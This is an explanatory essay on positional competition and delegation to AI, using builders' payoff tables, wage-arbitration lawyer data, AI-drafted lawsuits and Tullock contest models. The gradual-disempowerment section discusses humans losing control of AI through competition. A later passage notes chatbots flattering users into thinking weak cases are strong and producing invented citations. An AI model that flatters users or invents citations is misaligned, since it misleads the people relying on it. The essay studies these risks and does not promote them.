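# Positional competition and why relative gains from AI delegation cancel out

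## Competing for rank, and the argument that the gains cancel

In positional competition, a participant's reward depends on performance relative to rivals rather than on absolute performance. A sprinter who runs a personal best but finishes fourth wins no medal. Much of economic and political life works partly this way: one applicant gets the job, one side wins the lawsuit, one candidate takes the seat. People in all these contests now delegate part of their work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each may do better for a while. But if a tool improves everyone's performance equally, the ranking stays the same, and the rivals may have given something up to use it.

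### Hirsch and Frank on positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the terms "positional good" and "positional competition" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a book about why economic growth so often disappointed the people it made richer. Hirsch never clearly defined positional goods, but Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) reconstructs his meaning as scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as old master paintings, unspoilt coastline and leadership jobs. Growth cannot produce more of them, so they go to the people who rank highest in something else, usually money or qualifications. When more people want such a good, it becomes crowded, its price rises, or people must do more to qualify for it. The last outcome is the most relevant here. Candidates spend more years in education to reach jobs that people with less schooling used to get, while the number of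 jobs stays the same. Hirsch wrote, "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." Drissen notes in *A Losing Game* that economists and philosophers agree that this kind of competition is wasteful.

Hirsch called positional competition a zero-sum game, in which the winners' gains exactly equal the losers' losses. Drissen thinks this is hardly ever true of the competitions that philosophers now call positional. He prefers the term "win-lose", which means that one party gains only by making another worse off, but the amounts need not match. Many goods are also only partly positional. A big house gives its owner both status and shelter, and if the neighbours build bigger houses, only the owner's status suffers.

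Frank (2008), in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, emphasizes comparison, whereas Hirsch emphasized supply. Frank defines a positional good as one whose usefulness depends strongly on how it compares with others of its kind. A positional externality occurs when new purchases change the context in which people judge existing ones. For example, if some job candidates wear custom-tailored suits, everyone else's suit looks worse.

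Two thought experiments in Frank (2005), *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, show how a race for rank starts. Most people choose a 3,000-square-foot house among neighbours with 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house among neighbours with 6,000. But most choose four weeks of holiday where others get six over two weeks where others get one. People therefore give up free time to compete for bigger houses. If they cared as much about how their holidays compare with others' as about how their houses do, Frank points out, the attraction of getting ahead in one would exactly offset the penalty of falling behind in the other, and no race would start.

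*Should regulators care that we buy so many things* (Frank, 2024) discusses workplace safety, the case nearest to AI. A worker takes a riskier job at higher pay in order to bid for a house near a good school. Other workers do the same, so house prices near good schools rise, and half of all children still attend bottom-half schools. The workers are left with the extra risk. In 2001, Frank and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to account for this effect in the value of a statistical life, which the US government then set at about $4 million. They recommended a figure between $4.7 million and $7 million, because people value a safety improvement that everyone receives more than one they buy alone. Human oversight of AI is much like safety, because it slows work or costs money and seldom improves anyone's rank.

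Envy is not required for any of this. As Tyssedal stresses, a fixed supply of something people want for its own sake is enough.

### Delegation and the cancellation argument

Delegation means handing to an AI system a task or decision that a person used to do or check. For example, two builders in a small town quote for the same kitchen renovations, and customers tend to hire whoever sends a clear quote first. Both builders used to measure the room and price the job line by line in the evening. Then one starts giving photographs to an AI system, which prices the job and sends the quote within minutes, without the builder reading it. This builder wins jobs from the other and has free evenings again. But sometimes a quote leaves out the waste pipe, and the builder loses money on the job. After two years, the builder can no longer tell at a glance whether a price is right. These harms are examples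 of oversight loss, which is the harm that results when people stop checking or understanding delegated work. It includes errors and the loss of skill and of the ability to correct course.

The builder could go on reading the quotes, but that takes back some of the time saved. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as a crucial open question how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and expects accurate oversight of sensitive tasks to cost more. Signing off at the end does not replace that oversight. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. When an AI system draws up the options and frames the trade-offs, a manager can keep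 formal authority but lose real authority.

The cancellation argument runs as follows.

1. The reward depends on rank.
2. Delegating raises a competitor's performance relative to rivals who have not delegated.
3. The rivals follow.
4. Ranks return to roughly where they were.
5. The oversight loss remains.

Whether the competitors end up worse off than they began depends on three quantities. Let *g* be new value, the part of a delegator's gain that comes at no rival's expense (the free evenings). Let *s* be the transfer, the part taken from rivals (the extra jobs). Let *L* be the oversight loss. With the situation before AI set at zero, the payoffs are these, the first builder's before the second's:

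| | Second builder does not delegate | Second builder delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **First builder does not delegate** | 0, 0 | −*s*, *g* + *s* − *L* |
| **First builder delegates** | *g* + *s* − *L*, −*s* | *g* − *L*, *g* − *L* |

If both builders delegate, each takes *s* from the other and loses *s* to the other, so the transfer cancels and each ends up with *g* − *L*. Delegating changes a builder's payoff from 0 to *g* + *s* − *L* if the rival holds back, and from −*s* to *g* − *L* if the rival delegates. The difference is *g* + *s* − *L* in both cases, so each builder does better by delegating whenever *L* is smaller than *g* + *s*. But if both delegate, both finish below zero whenever *L* is larger than *g*. When *L* lies between *g* and *g* + *s*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each builder does better by delegating whatever the other does, but both would be better off if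 neither delegated.

Suppose *g* is 2, *s* is 5 and *L* is 4, in thousands of pounds a month. A builder who delegates alone gains 3, and the rival loses 5. If both delegate, each loses 2. A builder who then goes back to writing quotes carefully in the evening, while the other keeps delegating, loses 5 instead of 2. If *L* were 1, both would gain when both delegated, and if it were 8, neither would delegate.

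The positional share, *s* / (*g* + *s*), is the fraction of the lone delegator's gain that disappears when everyone delegates. For the builders it is 5/7, or about 71 percent. It can also measure exposure, because builders will accept any oversight loss from zero to *g* + *s*, and the positional share is the fraction of that range in which delegating leaves them both worse off. In a purely positional contest, where *g* is zero, any oversight loss that competitors will accept leaves everyone worse off.

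*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) also finds a prisoner's dilemma among firms that automate jobs and thereby shrink the demand they all depend on. A firm that automates keeps the whole cost saving but bears only 1/*N* of the lost demand, where *N* is the number of firms. A firm that holds back still loses demand when its rivals automate. Automating therefore remains each firm's best choice even if all of them acknowledge that collective restraint would raise profits. The harm comes from lost demand rather than competition for rank, so a prisoner's dilemma among AI adopters is not by itself evidence of positional competition.

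The table applies to builders who have equally good tools and care only about their own income. If one has a better AI system, ranks do not return to where they were, and that builder may stay ahead permanently. An army, unlike these builders, may value a rival's loss for its own sake. The table also leaves out customers, who may get faster or cheaper quotes, and any money the rivals waste on the race itself, which economists call dissipation.

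It also assumes that *s* is positive. In the negotiation experiment of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), when participants could let an AI delegate bargain for them, those who did not use it had a higher average surplus (0.218) than those who did (0.201). The adopters seem to have gained a little as well, though that estimate is only suggestive. The group's gains were limited because people delegated too little, since they distrusted the system or wanted to decide for themselves. It is easy to confuse a negotiation, which can enlarge the total to be divided, with a contest such as two builders quoting for one kitchen, which cannot.

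### What remains when everyone fails equally

Part of the oversight loss may also be relative, so the claim that the loss remains is less secure than it looks. Suppose a builder sends out a quote without reading it, and a silly mistake in it leads the customer to hire the other builder, who then gains the job. If both builders send out such mistakes equally often, the jobs they lose to each other balance, and this part of the loss cancels just as the transfer did.

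A delegator's loss has two parts, *r*, which the rival collects, and *h*, which is harm in absolute terms. The lone delegator then gets *g* + *s* − *r* − *h*, the rival gets −*s* + *r*, and two delegators get *g* − *h* each. Since *r* only shrinks the transfer, *h* alone belongs in the table as *L*, and counting every AI mistake as a lasting loss to the competitors overstates *L*.

A builder who forgets the waste pipe pays for it whatever the rival does, so that cost doesn't cancel out. Losing skill is only partly a relative disadvantage. If neither builder can price a kitchen unaided, neither has an edge over the other, but both are in trouble when the AI system fails or its supplier doubles the fee.

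Delegation can also harm people outside the contest. If a badly specified pipe floods the flat below, the neighbours suffer a loss, *x*, that the table does not include. If *L* is less than *g* but *L* + *x* exceeds *g* plus whatever the customers gain, delegation benefits both builders and still does net harm. This can happen without a prisoner's dilemma, and in a field where failures mostly harm outsiders, the competitors may be quite content with the outcome.

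### Gradual disempowerment, and the people in charge

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to humanity as a whole. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, with no sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thought, explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice weaken, and so does the implicit control that people have because institutions need them. Competition is a large part of why nobody stops. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose ground to firms that don't, states face the same pressure from other states, and those who resist are liable to be replaced. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that politicians would promise to keep humans in the loop and then find that competition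 prevented them from doing so.

One criticism of the argument is that rivals may not follow. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In real societies, a union, a court or an angry electorate can stop a whole industry from delegating, in which case the firms never face the choice in the table.

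*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post, grants that competition could strip most people of power but doubts that it would do the same to the few at the top. A small number of countries and AI companies lead the field, and perhaps dozens of people control them. The post assumes that AI systems do what their operators intend, so these people would have truthful and extremely capable advisers to warn them if they were competing so viciously that they would lose control themselves. They are also few enough to make a deal, and they interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

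The payoff table makes this objection more precise. Suppose two rivals each hold back as long as the other does, and delegate for good once the other has delegated. Restraint is then stable if the weight each puts on the next round, relative to the present one, is at least (*g* + *s* − *L*) / *s*. For the builders, this threshold is 0.6. It falls as *L* grows, and reaches zero when *L* equals *g* + *s*. A head of state who stands to lose all control has a very large *L*, so by this calculation the people in charge should be the least likely to fall into the trap.

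The calculation holds only if each side can see what the other has done and a head start isn't decisive. The post gives a reason to doubt this when it makes the best case for the other side. One country's AI could verify another's only by inspecting its training data and code, and the second country would refuse for fear of giving away an advantage. Replies from the paper's team add other reasons. The parties must divide the gains from cooperation, and no division is obviously right. Some leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power followed by handing everything to their AI, and each who does puts pressure on the rest. Another reply is that the people nominally in charge may not hold real power even now, as with the British monarch.

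Duvenaud also cites the kings, but a commenter on the post pointed out that this example is weaker than it looks. Charles I was executed, rebels overthrew James II, and later monarchs, aware of those precedents, gave way knowing very well what they were losing.

Saying that leaders would give up control in small steps does little to answer the objection. If a leader gains more than they lose at each step, they also gain overall, unless the losses compound, for instance because the tenth delegation removes the means of reversing the other nine. Truthful advice should reveal this in advance. An answer to the objection would therefore have to show that the losses compound, and that leaders who have been told this would still delegate, because they cannot verify one another's restraint or because the losses would come after their time. The post asks for concrete trade-offs of this kind and an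 estimate of how strong the incentives are, but the replies mostly offer mechanisms and analogies. Until someone supplies the estimates, the argument is much stronger for contests with thousands of entrants, who cannot watch one another or strike a bargain, than for the handful of people at the top.

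## Lawyers in wage arbitration, and AI in the courts

Economists have measured all four cells of the payoff table for an older kind of delegation, hiring a lawyer, whereas the builders' numbers were only an illustration. In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013) collected 814 disputes over police and firefighters' pay that went to arbitration in New Jersey between 1978 and 1995. Some towns and unions hired lawyers and others argued their own case, so the records show how much a lawyer helped against opponents with and without one.

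### Final-offer arbitration in New Jersey

State law sent a town and its police or fire union to arbitration if they had not agreed on pay 60 days before their contract expired. Under final-offer arbitration, each side proposes a raise and the arbitrator must choose one of the two proposals. Suppose the town offers 2 percent and the union asks for 6 percent. An arbitrator who thinks 3.5 percent is fair will choose the town's offer because it is closer. The town wins if the arbitrator's own figure is below the midpoint of 4 percent, and the union wins if it is above.

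Call the offers *m* and *n*, and suppose that arbitrators' private figures follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The employer then wins with probability

Φ( [(*m* + *n*)/2 − *μ*] / *σ* ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A union's lawyer tries to raise *μ* and an employer's lawyer tries to lower it. Win rates at given offers therefore reveal how far a lawyer moves the arbitrator.

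Employers won 41 percent of cases when neither side had a lawyer, 71 percent when only they had one, 19 percent when only the union did, and 45 percent when both did. After adjusting for the offers, Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that an employer's lawyer lowered the arbitrator's preferred raise by about 2.5 percentage points and a union's lawyer increased it by about 2.1. For either side, having a lawyer improved the chance of winning by about 25 percentage points.

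A lawyer cost much less than the expected gain from hiring one. Legal fees came to about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer, while a permanent 1 percent raise was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer. The two offers were typically about 2 percentage points apart, so raising the chance of winning by 25 percentage points was worth half a percent of pay, or roughly $62,000 for a force of 50. If both sides hired lawyers, they spent up to $20,000 in total and got about the same result as if neither had. In the payoff table, the transfer *s* is about $62,000, the fee takes the place of *L*, and the positional share is close to 100 percent.

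A low fee also makes restraint harder to sustain. The formula that gave a threshold of 0.6 for the builders gives about 0.92 for this union, so it would hold back only if it cared almost as much about the next dispute as about the current one. Many parties could not count on a next dispute. In 319 of the 814 cases, the town and union had never been to arbitration before.

Restraint faded as the share of cases in which both sides had lawyers rose from 30 percent in 1978 to 67 percent between 1990 and 1995. By the end, each side was hiring one about 90 percent of the time. Unions reached that rate first, which may be why employers won only 39 percent of cases over the whole period. Employers seem to have learned from experience, since 57 percent of those new to arbitration hired a lawyer, compared with 68 percent of those with at least four earlier cases. Hiring first gave a side an advantage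 because proceedings lasted months and an opponent might not respond until the next hearing. Ashenfelter and colleagues point out that if the opponent could have hired a lawyer instantly, the first to hire would have gained nothing and there would have been no prisoner's dilemma.

At first, lawyers created some value as well as competing over a fixed sum. Parties often end up in arbitration because both are too optimistic about what the arbitrator will decide, and a lawyer can talk a client out of an unrealistic offer. Between 1978 and 1983, the two sides' offers were about 0.6 points closer together when the employer had a lawyer. This effect disappeared after 1983, and union lawyers never had a detectable effect. So delegation may create value while clients are inexperienced, then become almost purely positional.

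The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned lawyers at random. If lawyers turn away weak cases, their clients will win more often even if the lawyers make no difference. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this matters less for wages than for other disputes, because a lawyer can strengthen a wage case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. They also cite field studies that offered people lawyers at random and mostly found some benefit. A less obvious weakness is that only 61 cases had no lawyer on either side. With so few, the true difference behind the 41 and 45 percent win rates could be anything from about 9 points in one direction to 17 in the other. The advantage of being the only side with a lawyer is much better established than the claim that two lawyers cancel each other out exactly.

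### Three other kinds of dispute

Ashenfelter and colleagues found a similar pattern in three earlier studies, which covered workers' grievances over dismissal, civil claims that a Pittsburgh court sent to arbitration, and child custody in two California counties.

| Dispute, and outcome for one side | Neither has a lawyer | Only this side has one | Only the opponent has one | Both have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
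| New Jersey pay: employer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Dismissal: union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Pittsburgh claims: share of claim awarded to plaintiff | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| California custody: mother gets custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

Custody fits the pattern least well, since mothers did 10 points worse when both parents had lawyers than when neither did. This may be mostly because fathers who hired lawyers were more likely to want custody. Nearly all the mothers wanted it, but only a minority of fathers did.

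A plaintiff's lawyer in Pittsburgh would traditionally take a third of the award. If the defendant has no lawyer, hiring one raises the plaintiff's award from 60 to 82 percent of the claim, but the plaintiff keeps only 55 percent after the fee. If the defendant has a lawyer, hiring one raises what the plaintiff keeps from 24 to 43 percent. Plaintiffs therefore hire lawyers mainly to counter the defendant's, and when both sides have lawyers the plaintiff keeps 17 points less of the claim than when neither does. Defendants have more reason to hire first, because a lawyer saves them 36 points against an unrepresented plaintiff.

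Some unions and employers have agreed to limit their use of lawyers against each other. Their contracts provide for "expedited arbitration" of minor grievances, which usually bans lawyers and produces decisions that set no precedent. The ban is easier to maintain because the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other and can easily see whether a lawyer is at the hearing. A ban on drafting with AI would be much harder to enforce.

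### More people sue without a lawyer

AI has so far changed the courts mostly by helping people who have no lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of cases in which someone represented themselves was about 11 percent for almost two decades, then rose to 16.8 percent by the 2025 fiscal year. Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose number doubled from about 19,700 to 39,200 a year, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would not have sued before.

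Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector of AI writing on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022, 1 percent of those filed in 2023, and 18 percent of those filed in early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers and probably overrepresented them. The share may be higher in state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a Stanford study that found signs of AI writing in over a third of the non-debt civil suits filed in two California counties in 2026.

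Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that none of this proves AI caused the rise. Household debt was growing over the same years, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. In 2025, when the largest jump came, the federal government was also withdrawing from consumer protection and civil rights enforcement, which left people to bring their own cases. The debt explanation fits poorly, because people sued over debts are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. The withdrawal of enforcement explains the rise better than debt does, since it would produce more plaintiffs in 2025, especially in civil rights cases.

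Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors. Some wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers, paraphrasing can defeat them, and the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not include legal text. But Shah and Levy's 800 older complaints were legal text, and the detector wrongly flagged only one of them, so it is hard to attribute the 18 percent to false alarms. If the detector misses paraphrased AI text, the true share is higher than 18 percent.

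Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, come closer to testing causation. They compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts, so that anything affecting both groups equally, such as a change in how clerks record cases, would cancel out. By 2025 self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 points after they removed an earlier trend. This comparison can't rule out the effect of a withdrawal of federal enforcement, which mostly affects people outside prison. Zhang and colleagues also found that filings did not rise in California's small-claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and the complaint is a one-page form. Hardship should have pushed people into those courts too, whereas a drafting tool is of little use there. AI is therefore probably responsible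 for a good part of the federal increase, but nobody has yet separated its share from the effects of politics in 2025.

### Does AI make the parties more equal?

In New Jersey both sides could afford a lawyer, and both eventually hired one. But a person suing a company often has no lawyer, while the company nearly always has one. In the Pittsburgh table, plaintiffs in this position received 24 percent of their claim, compared with 65 percent when both sides had lawyers and 60 percent when neither did. If AI could do a lawyer's work, these plaintiffs would gain about 40 percentage points at almost no cost. The defendant would pay for the gain, so it would be a transfer, but it would not cancel out, because the defendant already has a lawyer. The result would be roughly the same as when neither side has one.

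So far this has not happened. Self-represented plaintiffs in federal courts lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy find that self-represented parties still clearly win fewer than 1 percent of cases that end within 180 days. Judges dismiss 63 percent of these cases, up from 60 percent, and 23 percent settle, up from 20 percent.

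*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, scored 12,842 self-filed complaints for three habits of AI prose: sentences of similar length, certain favourite words and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints not written on a standard court form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after the release of ChatGPT. High-scoring complaints cited more law than the rest, at 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4, but judges dismissed them more often, at 61.1 percent against 53.6 percent. They were also more likely to end before the defendant answered, at 47.8 percent against 39.0 percent. The study found no sign that they won more often, although only 47 of them had reached a clear judgment for either side.

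These results are compatible with the stable outcomes that Shah and Levy report. If about 14 percent of complaints are 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point. The results also don't show that AI harms the people who use it. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may add polish without adding the specific facts a federal complaint needs, that easier drafting may bring in weaker cases, and that chatbots may flatter users into thinking a poor case is good. If weaker cases explain the gap, the same people might have done no better with complaints they wrote themselves, and many would never have filed. High-scoring complaints came disproportionately from first-time filers (79 percent against 70 percent).

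Even with an unchanged win rate, more filings mean more people get something. The number of self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of these settlements presumably compensated people for real wrongs that would otherwise have gone unanswered, and others were paid to end nuisance suits, but the counts don't show how many were of each kind. The poorest litigants do not seem to be the main beneficiaries, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42 to 36 percent.

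Even if both sides use the same chatbot, the side with a lawyer may well get more out of it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering (2026)* argues that lay people's prompts differ from lawyers' prompts in ways that resemble the conditions under which language models do badly. A lawyer knows which facts matter and can often recognize a bad answer.

AI has a better chance of equalising the parties in state-court suits over debt and rent, where the defendant is the one who needs help. Stanford Law School's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* reports that many defendants never appear, so the plaintiff wins by default. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments (2026)* reports an audit of 188 default judgments in California debt cases, of which 32 percent had defects that required amendment, 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award, and 4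 percent should not have gone through. A defendant who used AI to file a competent answer might catch mistakes like these, and a more accurate judgment creates value even though the money only changes hands. But Georgetown Law warns that debt collectors can also use AI to file in bulk, and they already know the procedure.

### Who does the extra reading

In New Jersey wage arbitration, each side paid for its own lawyer. AI makes filing in court much easier, but much of the work falls on whoever has to read the filings. By the second quarter of 2025, court record entries from self-represented cases had risen 158 percent per court, counting only each case's first 180 days. Entries per case rose 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the increase came from growth in the number of cases.

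Lawyers are filing more too. Shah and Levy found that in cases where the parties have lawyers, entries per case rose 23 percent, from 18.2 to 22.5. That is a smaller rise than in self-represented cases, but there are about five times as many cases with lawyers. If these averages hold nationwide, the extra entries per case add up to roughly 880,000 a year in cases with lawyers, compared with about 570,000 from all the growth in self-represented cases. The estimate is rough because the averages come from 54 of the 94 federal districts and nobody knows how much of the lawyers' increase is due to AI. Still, it supports Georgetown Law's complaint that people without lawyers get too much of the blame.

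An entry can be anything from a long motion to a one-line scheduling order, so these counts do not measure hours of work. Cases also take no longer to finish than before, which suggests that courts are coping for now. Self-filed cases do tend to need more of a judge's attention per page, because judges must read the filings generously and screen them for frivolous claims. Invented citations add to the work, since someone has to look each one up. Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that the law professor Harry Surden, speaking at a conference in April 2026, said there were at least 1,000 known incidents of lawyers filing invented citations in federal courts.

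The harm to outsiders, which the previous section called *x*, is therefore substantial here. Taxpayers fund the courts, and other litigants will wait longer if judges fall behind. Opponents are harmed too. For example, *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) quotes lawyers who say mortgage companies now face a wave of self-filed suits with fabricated citations and long-discredited arguments. The effort of writing a complaint used to limit how many people sued. That limit was crude and kept out good claims along with bad ones, but the $405 federal filing fee does not replace it.

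Courts cannot easily expand to meet the demand. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships, and interim guidance forbids federal judges to draft opinions with AI. Some judges have begun to ration their attention. In November 2026 a Florida appeal court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing his own papers after he allegedly "flooded" a trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated, as Hill (2026) reports in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*. A blanket ban on AI for people without lawyers would be hard to enforce and would shut out people with good claims. Cohen-Sasson therefore recommends that courts train staff, sort cases faster and carefully test their own AI tools.

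A court that uses AI becomes a delegator itself. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that judges in California are already testing an AI assistant, and that litigants may not know whether it has reviewed their case. The California debt audit team found that human reviewers in a simulated court caught defects more accurately and quickly with an AI assistant that cited the original documents. But losing oversight matters more when judges delegate than when litigants do. A litigant who files an unchecked complaint mostly damages one case, and the opponent has a strong incentive to point out any mistake. If judges stop checking a system that misreads a certain kind of claim, the error can recur in every such case they hear.

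## Contest models: how much of a prize is spent in winning it

Economists model rivalries like the one between New Jersey's towns and police unions as contests, in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize and the losers don't get their spending back. Dissipation is the fraction of the prize's value that the rivals spend in total. Contest models let us calculate this fraction and work out who gains when AI makes competing cheaper.

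### Rent-seeking and Tullock's lottery

Economists used to treat a monopolist's profit as a transfer from customers to the owner. In 1967 Gordon Tullock argued that it can be a real loss, because people spend money trying to win or keep a monopoly and that spending produces nothing. He compared this to theft. Stealing $100 leaves total wealth unchanged, but the time all the thieves spent planning is lost. Anne Krueger named the behaviour "rent seeking" in 1974, where a rent is a privileged benefit that a competitive market would not provide. Hillman and Long (2017) recount in *Rent Seeking* that the early writers assumed rivals would spend the full value of the prize.

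Tullock's 1980 model replaced that assumption with a calculation. It resembles a lottery in which rivals buy tickets. Suppose *n* rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and rival *i* makes effort *e*ᵢ at a cost of *c* per unit. The rival wins with probability

*p*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ^*r* / (*e*₁^*r* + … + *e*ₙ^*r*).

The exponent *r*, called decisiveness from here on, determines how strongly a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. Someone who makes twice the effort of a single opponent wins two-thirds of the time if *r* is 1 and four-fifths of the time if *r* is 2.

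Rival *i* expects to keep *p*ᵢ*V* − *ce*ᵢ. More effort pays until the last unit costs as much as it adds to expected winnings, which happens when

*r* *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)*V* = *ce*ᵢ.

The right-hand side is the rival's spending. Identical rivals each win with probability 1/*n*, so each spends *rV*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend

*r*(*n* − 1)/*n* × *V*.

If *r* is 1, two rivals spend half the prize between them, and ten spend 90 percent of it. The formula holds as long as *r* is no greater than *n*/(*n* − 1). Above that, it implies that the rivals spend more in total than the prize is worth, so they would do better to stay out.

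The cost of effort, *c*, does not appear in the result. If AI halves it for everyone, each rival makes twice as much effort, spends the same amount and wins just as often. This is a theorem when rivals are identical, indifferent to risk and pay a constant cost per unit of effort. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, find that *c* also drops out when rivals divide the prize and value each extra dollar less than the one before. *Search Contests* (2026) finds the same in a different model, where *N* rivals pay for random draws until they get one good enough. Each makes *W*/(*Nc*) draws on average for a prize of *W*, so halving the cost of a draw, *c*, doubles the number of draws and total spending stays at *W*.

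### When AI makes effort cheaper

With a prize of 100, two rivals and *r* = 1, each rival spends 25 without AI, wins half the time and keeps 25 on average. Suppose AI then halves the cost of effort for one of them. The equation above implies that two rivals always spend equal amounts, so the one with AI gets twice as much effort for the money and wins two-thirds of the time. Each spends 22.2, and on average the rival with AI keeps 44.4 and the other keeps 11.1. Once both have AI, each keeps 25 again.

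Oversight loss, *L*, can then be subtracted from the payoff of anyone who delegates:

| | Second rival does not delegate | Second rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **First rival does not delegate** | 25, 25 | 11.1, 44.4 − *L* |
| **First rival delegates** | 44.4 − *L*, 11.1 | 25 − *L*, 25 − *L* |

Before subtracting *L*, a rival gains 19.4 by delegating first and 13.9 by delegating second. If *L* is below 13.9, both delegate and each ends with 25 − *L*. With a loss of 10, for example, each keeps 15, and if only one stopped delegating, it would keep just 11.1. If *L* is between 13.9 and 19.4, only one rival delegates, though the model does not determine which. With a loss of 16, the one that delegates keeps 28.4 and the other keeps 11.1, for a total of 39.5 instead of 50. If *L* is above 19.4, neither delegates.

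No value of *L* makes both rivals better off. This differs from the builders' table, where some new value remained when both delegated. Of the lone delegator's gain of 19.4, 13.9 comes from the rival and the rest from lower spending, because a lopsided contest attracts less effort. That saving disappears when the rival also delegates, so the positional share is 100 percent.

Better AI makes the trap worse. If it cuts the cost of effort by nine-tenths instead of half, delegating after a rival has done so is worth 24.2, so both rivals will delegate even when the oversight loss takes almost everything they would otherwise keep.

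These figures treat *L* as a fixed loss from delegating, such as a lost skill. A loss that grows with the amount of work, such as a damaging error on every twentieth page, adds to *c* instead. The rivals then produce fewer pages, and each still keeps 25, so in this model only the fixed part of the loss leaves them worse off. But if some pages harm people outside the contest and AI doubles the number of pages, that harm doubles too unless the pages get better.

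Crowded contests work differently because each rival keeps so little of the prize. With ten rivals and a prize of 100, each keeps only 1. The first to halve its costs by delegating would keep 27.7 before any oversight loss, but all ten will delegate only if *L* is below 1. If *L* is 3, five delegate and keep 1 each, while the other five drop out with nothing. The cancellation argument assumes that rivals follow the first delegator, but in a crowded contest many may drop out instead.

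### If AI makes contests more decisive

AI could raise *r* as well as lower *c*. If judges use it to score entries more consistently, luck matters less and a small lead counts for more. AI may also change how quickly cost rises with effort. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) notes that a contest in which cost rises as effort to the power *γ* is equivalent to one with a constant unit cost and *r* = 1/*γ*. People tire, so the tenth hour spent on a bid is harder than the first, but an AI system's tenth draft costs about as much as its first. If *γ* fell from 2 to 1, *r* would rise from 0.5 to 1. Two rivals would then together spend 50 percent of the prize instead of 25 percent, and each would keep an average of 25 percent instead of 37.5 percent, even if delegation caused no oversight loss.

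The incentive to delegate survives such a change. Suppose AI halves its user's costs, and *r* rises from 1 to 1.25 as soon as either rival uses it. Before subtracting any oversight loss *L*, a lone user keeps 44.4 and the other rival 3.6. If both use it, they keep 18.8 each. Both will delegate whenever *L* is below about 15.2, though each would keep 25 if neither did.

At *r* = 2, two equal rivals keep nothing. As *r* rises without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which whoever makes the most effort always wins and no one recovers their effort. Hillman and Long explain that equal rivals then choose their effort at random, because an opponent could slightly exceed any fixed level, and on average they spend the entire prize between them. If AI halves one rival's costs, that rival keeps 50 and the other still keeps nothing. If the second rival also delegated, both would keep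 nothing, so even a tiny oversight loss deters it. Extremely decisive contests therefore tend to lead only one rival to delegate, while moderately decisive ones lead both to do so.

AI might also lower *r*. If every entry is equally polished, a judge may choose almost at random, so rivals have less reason to spend. They would keep more of the prize, but whoever wanted the best entry would be worse off.

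### Why lobbying costs so little

Lobbyists spend far less than the favours they seek are worth, a puzzle known as the Tullock paradox. The two sides in wage arbitration also spend far less than the amount at stake. The gap between their offers was typically worth roughly $250,000 to a force of 50, so $20,000 in legal fees was about 8 percent of the prize. The simple model with *r* = 1 predicts 50 percent.

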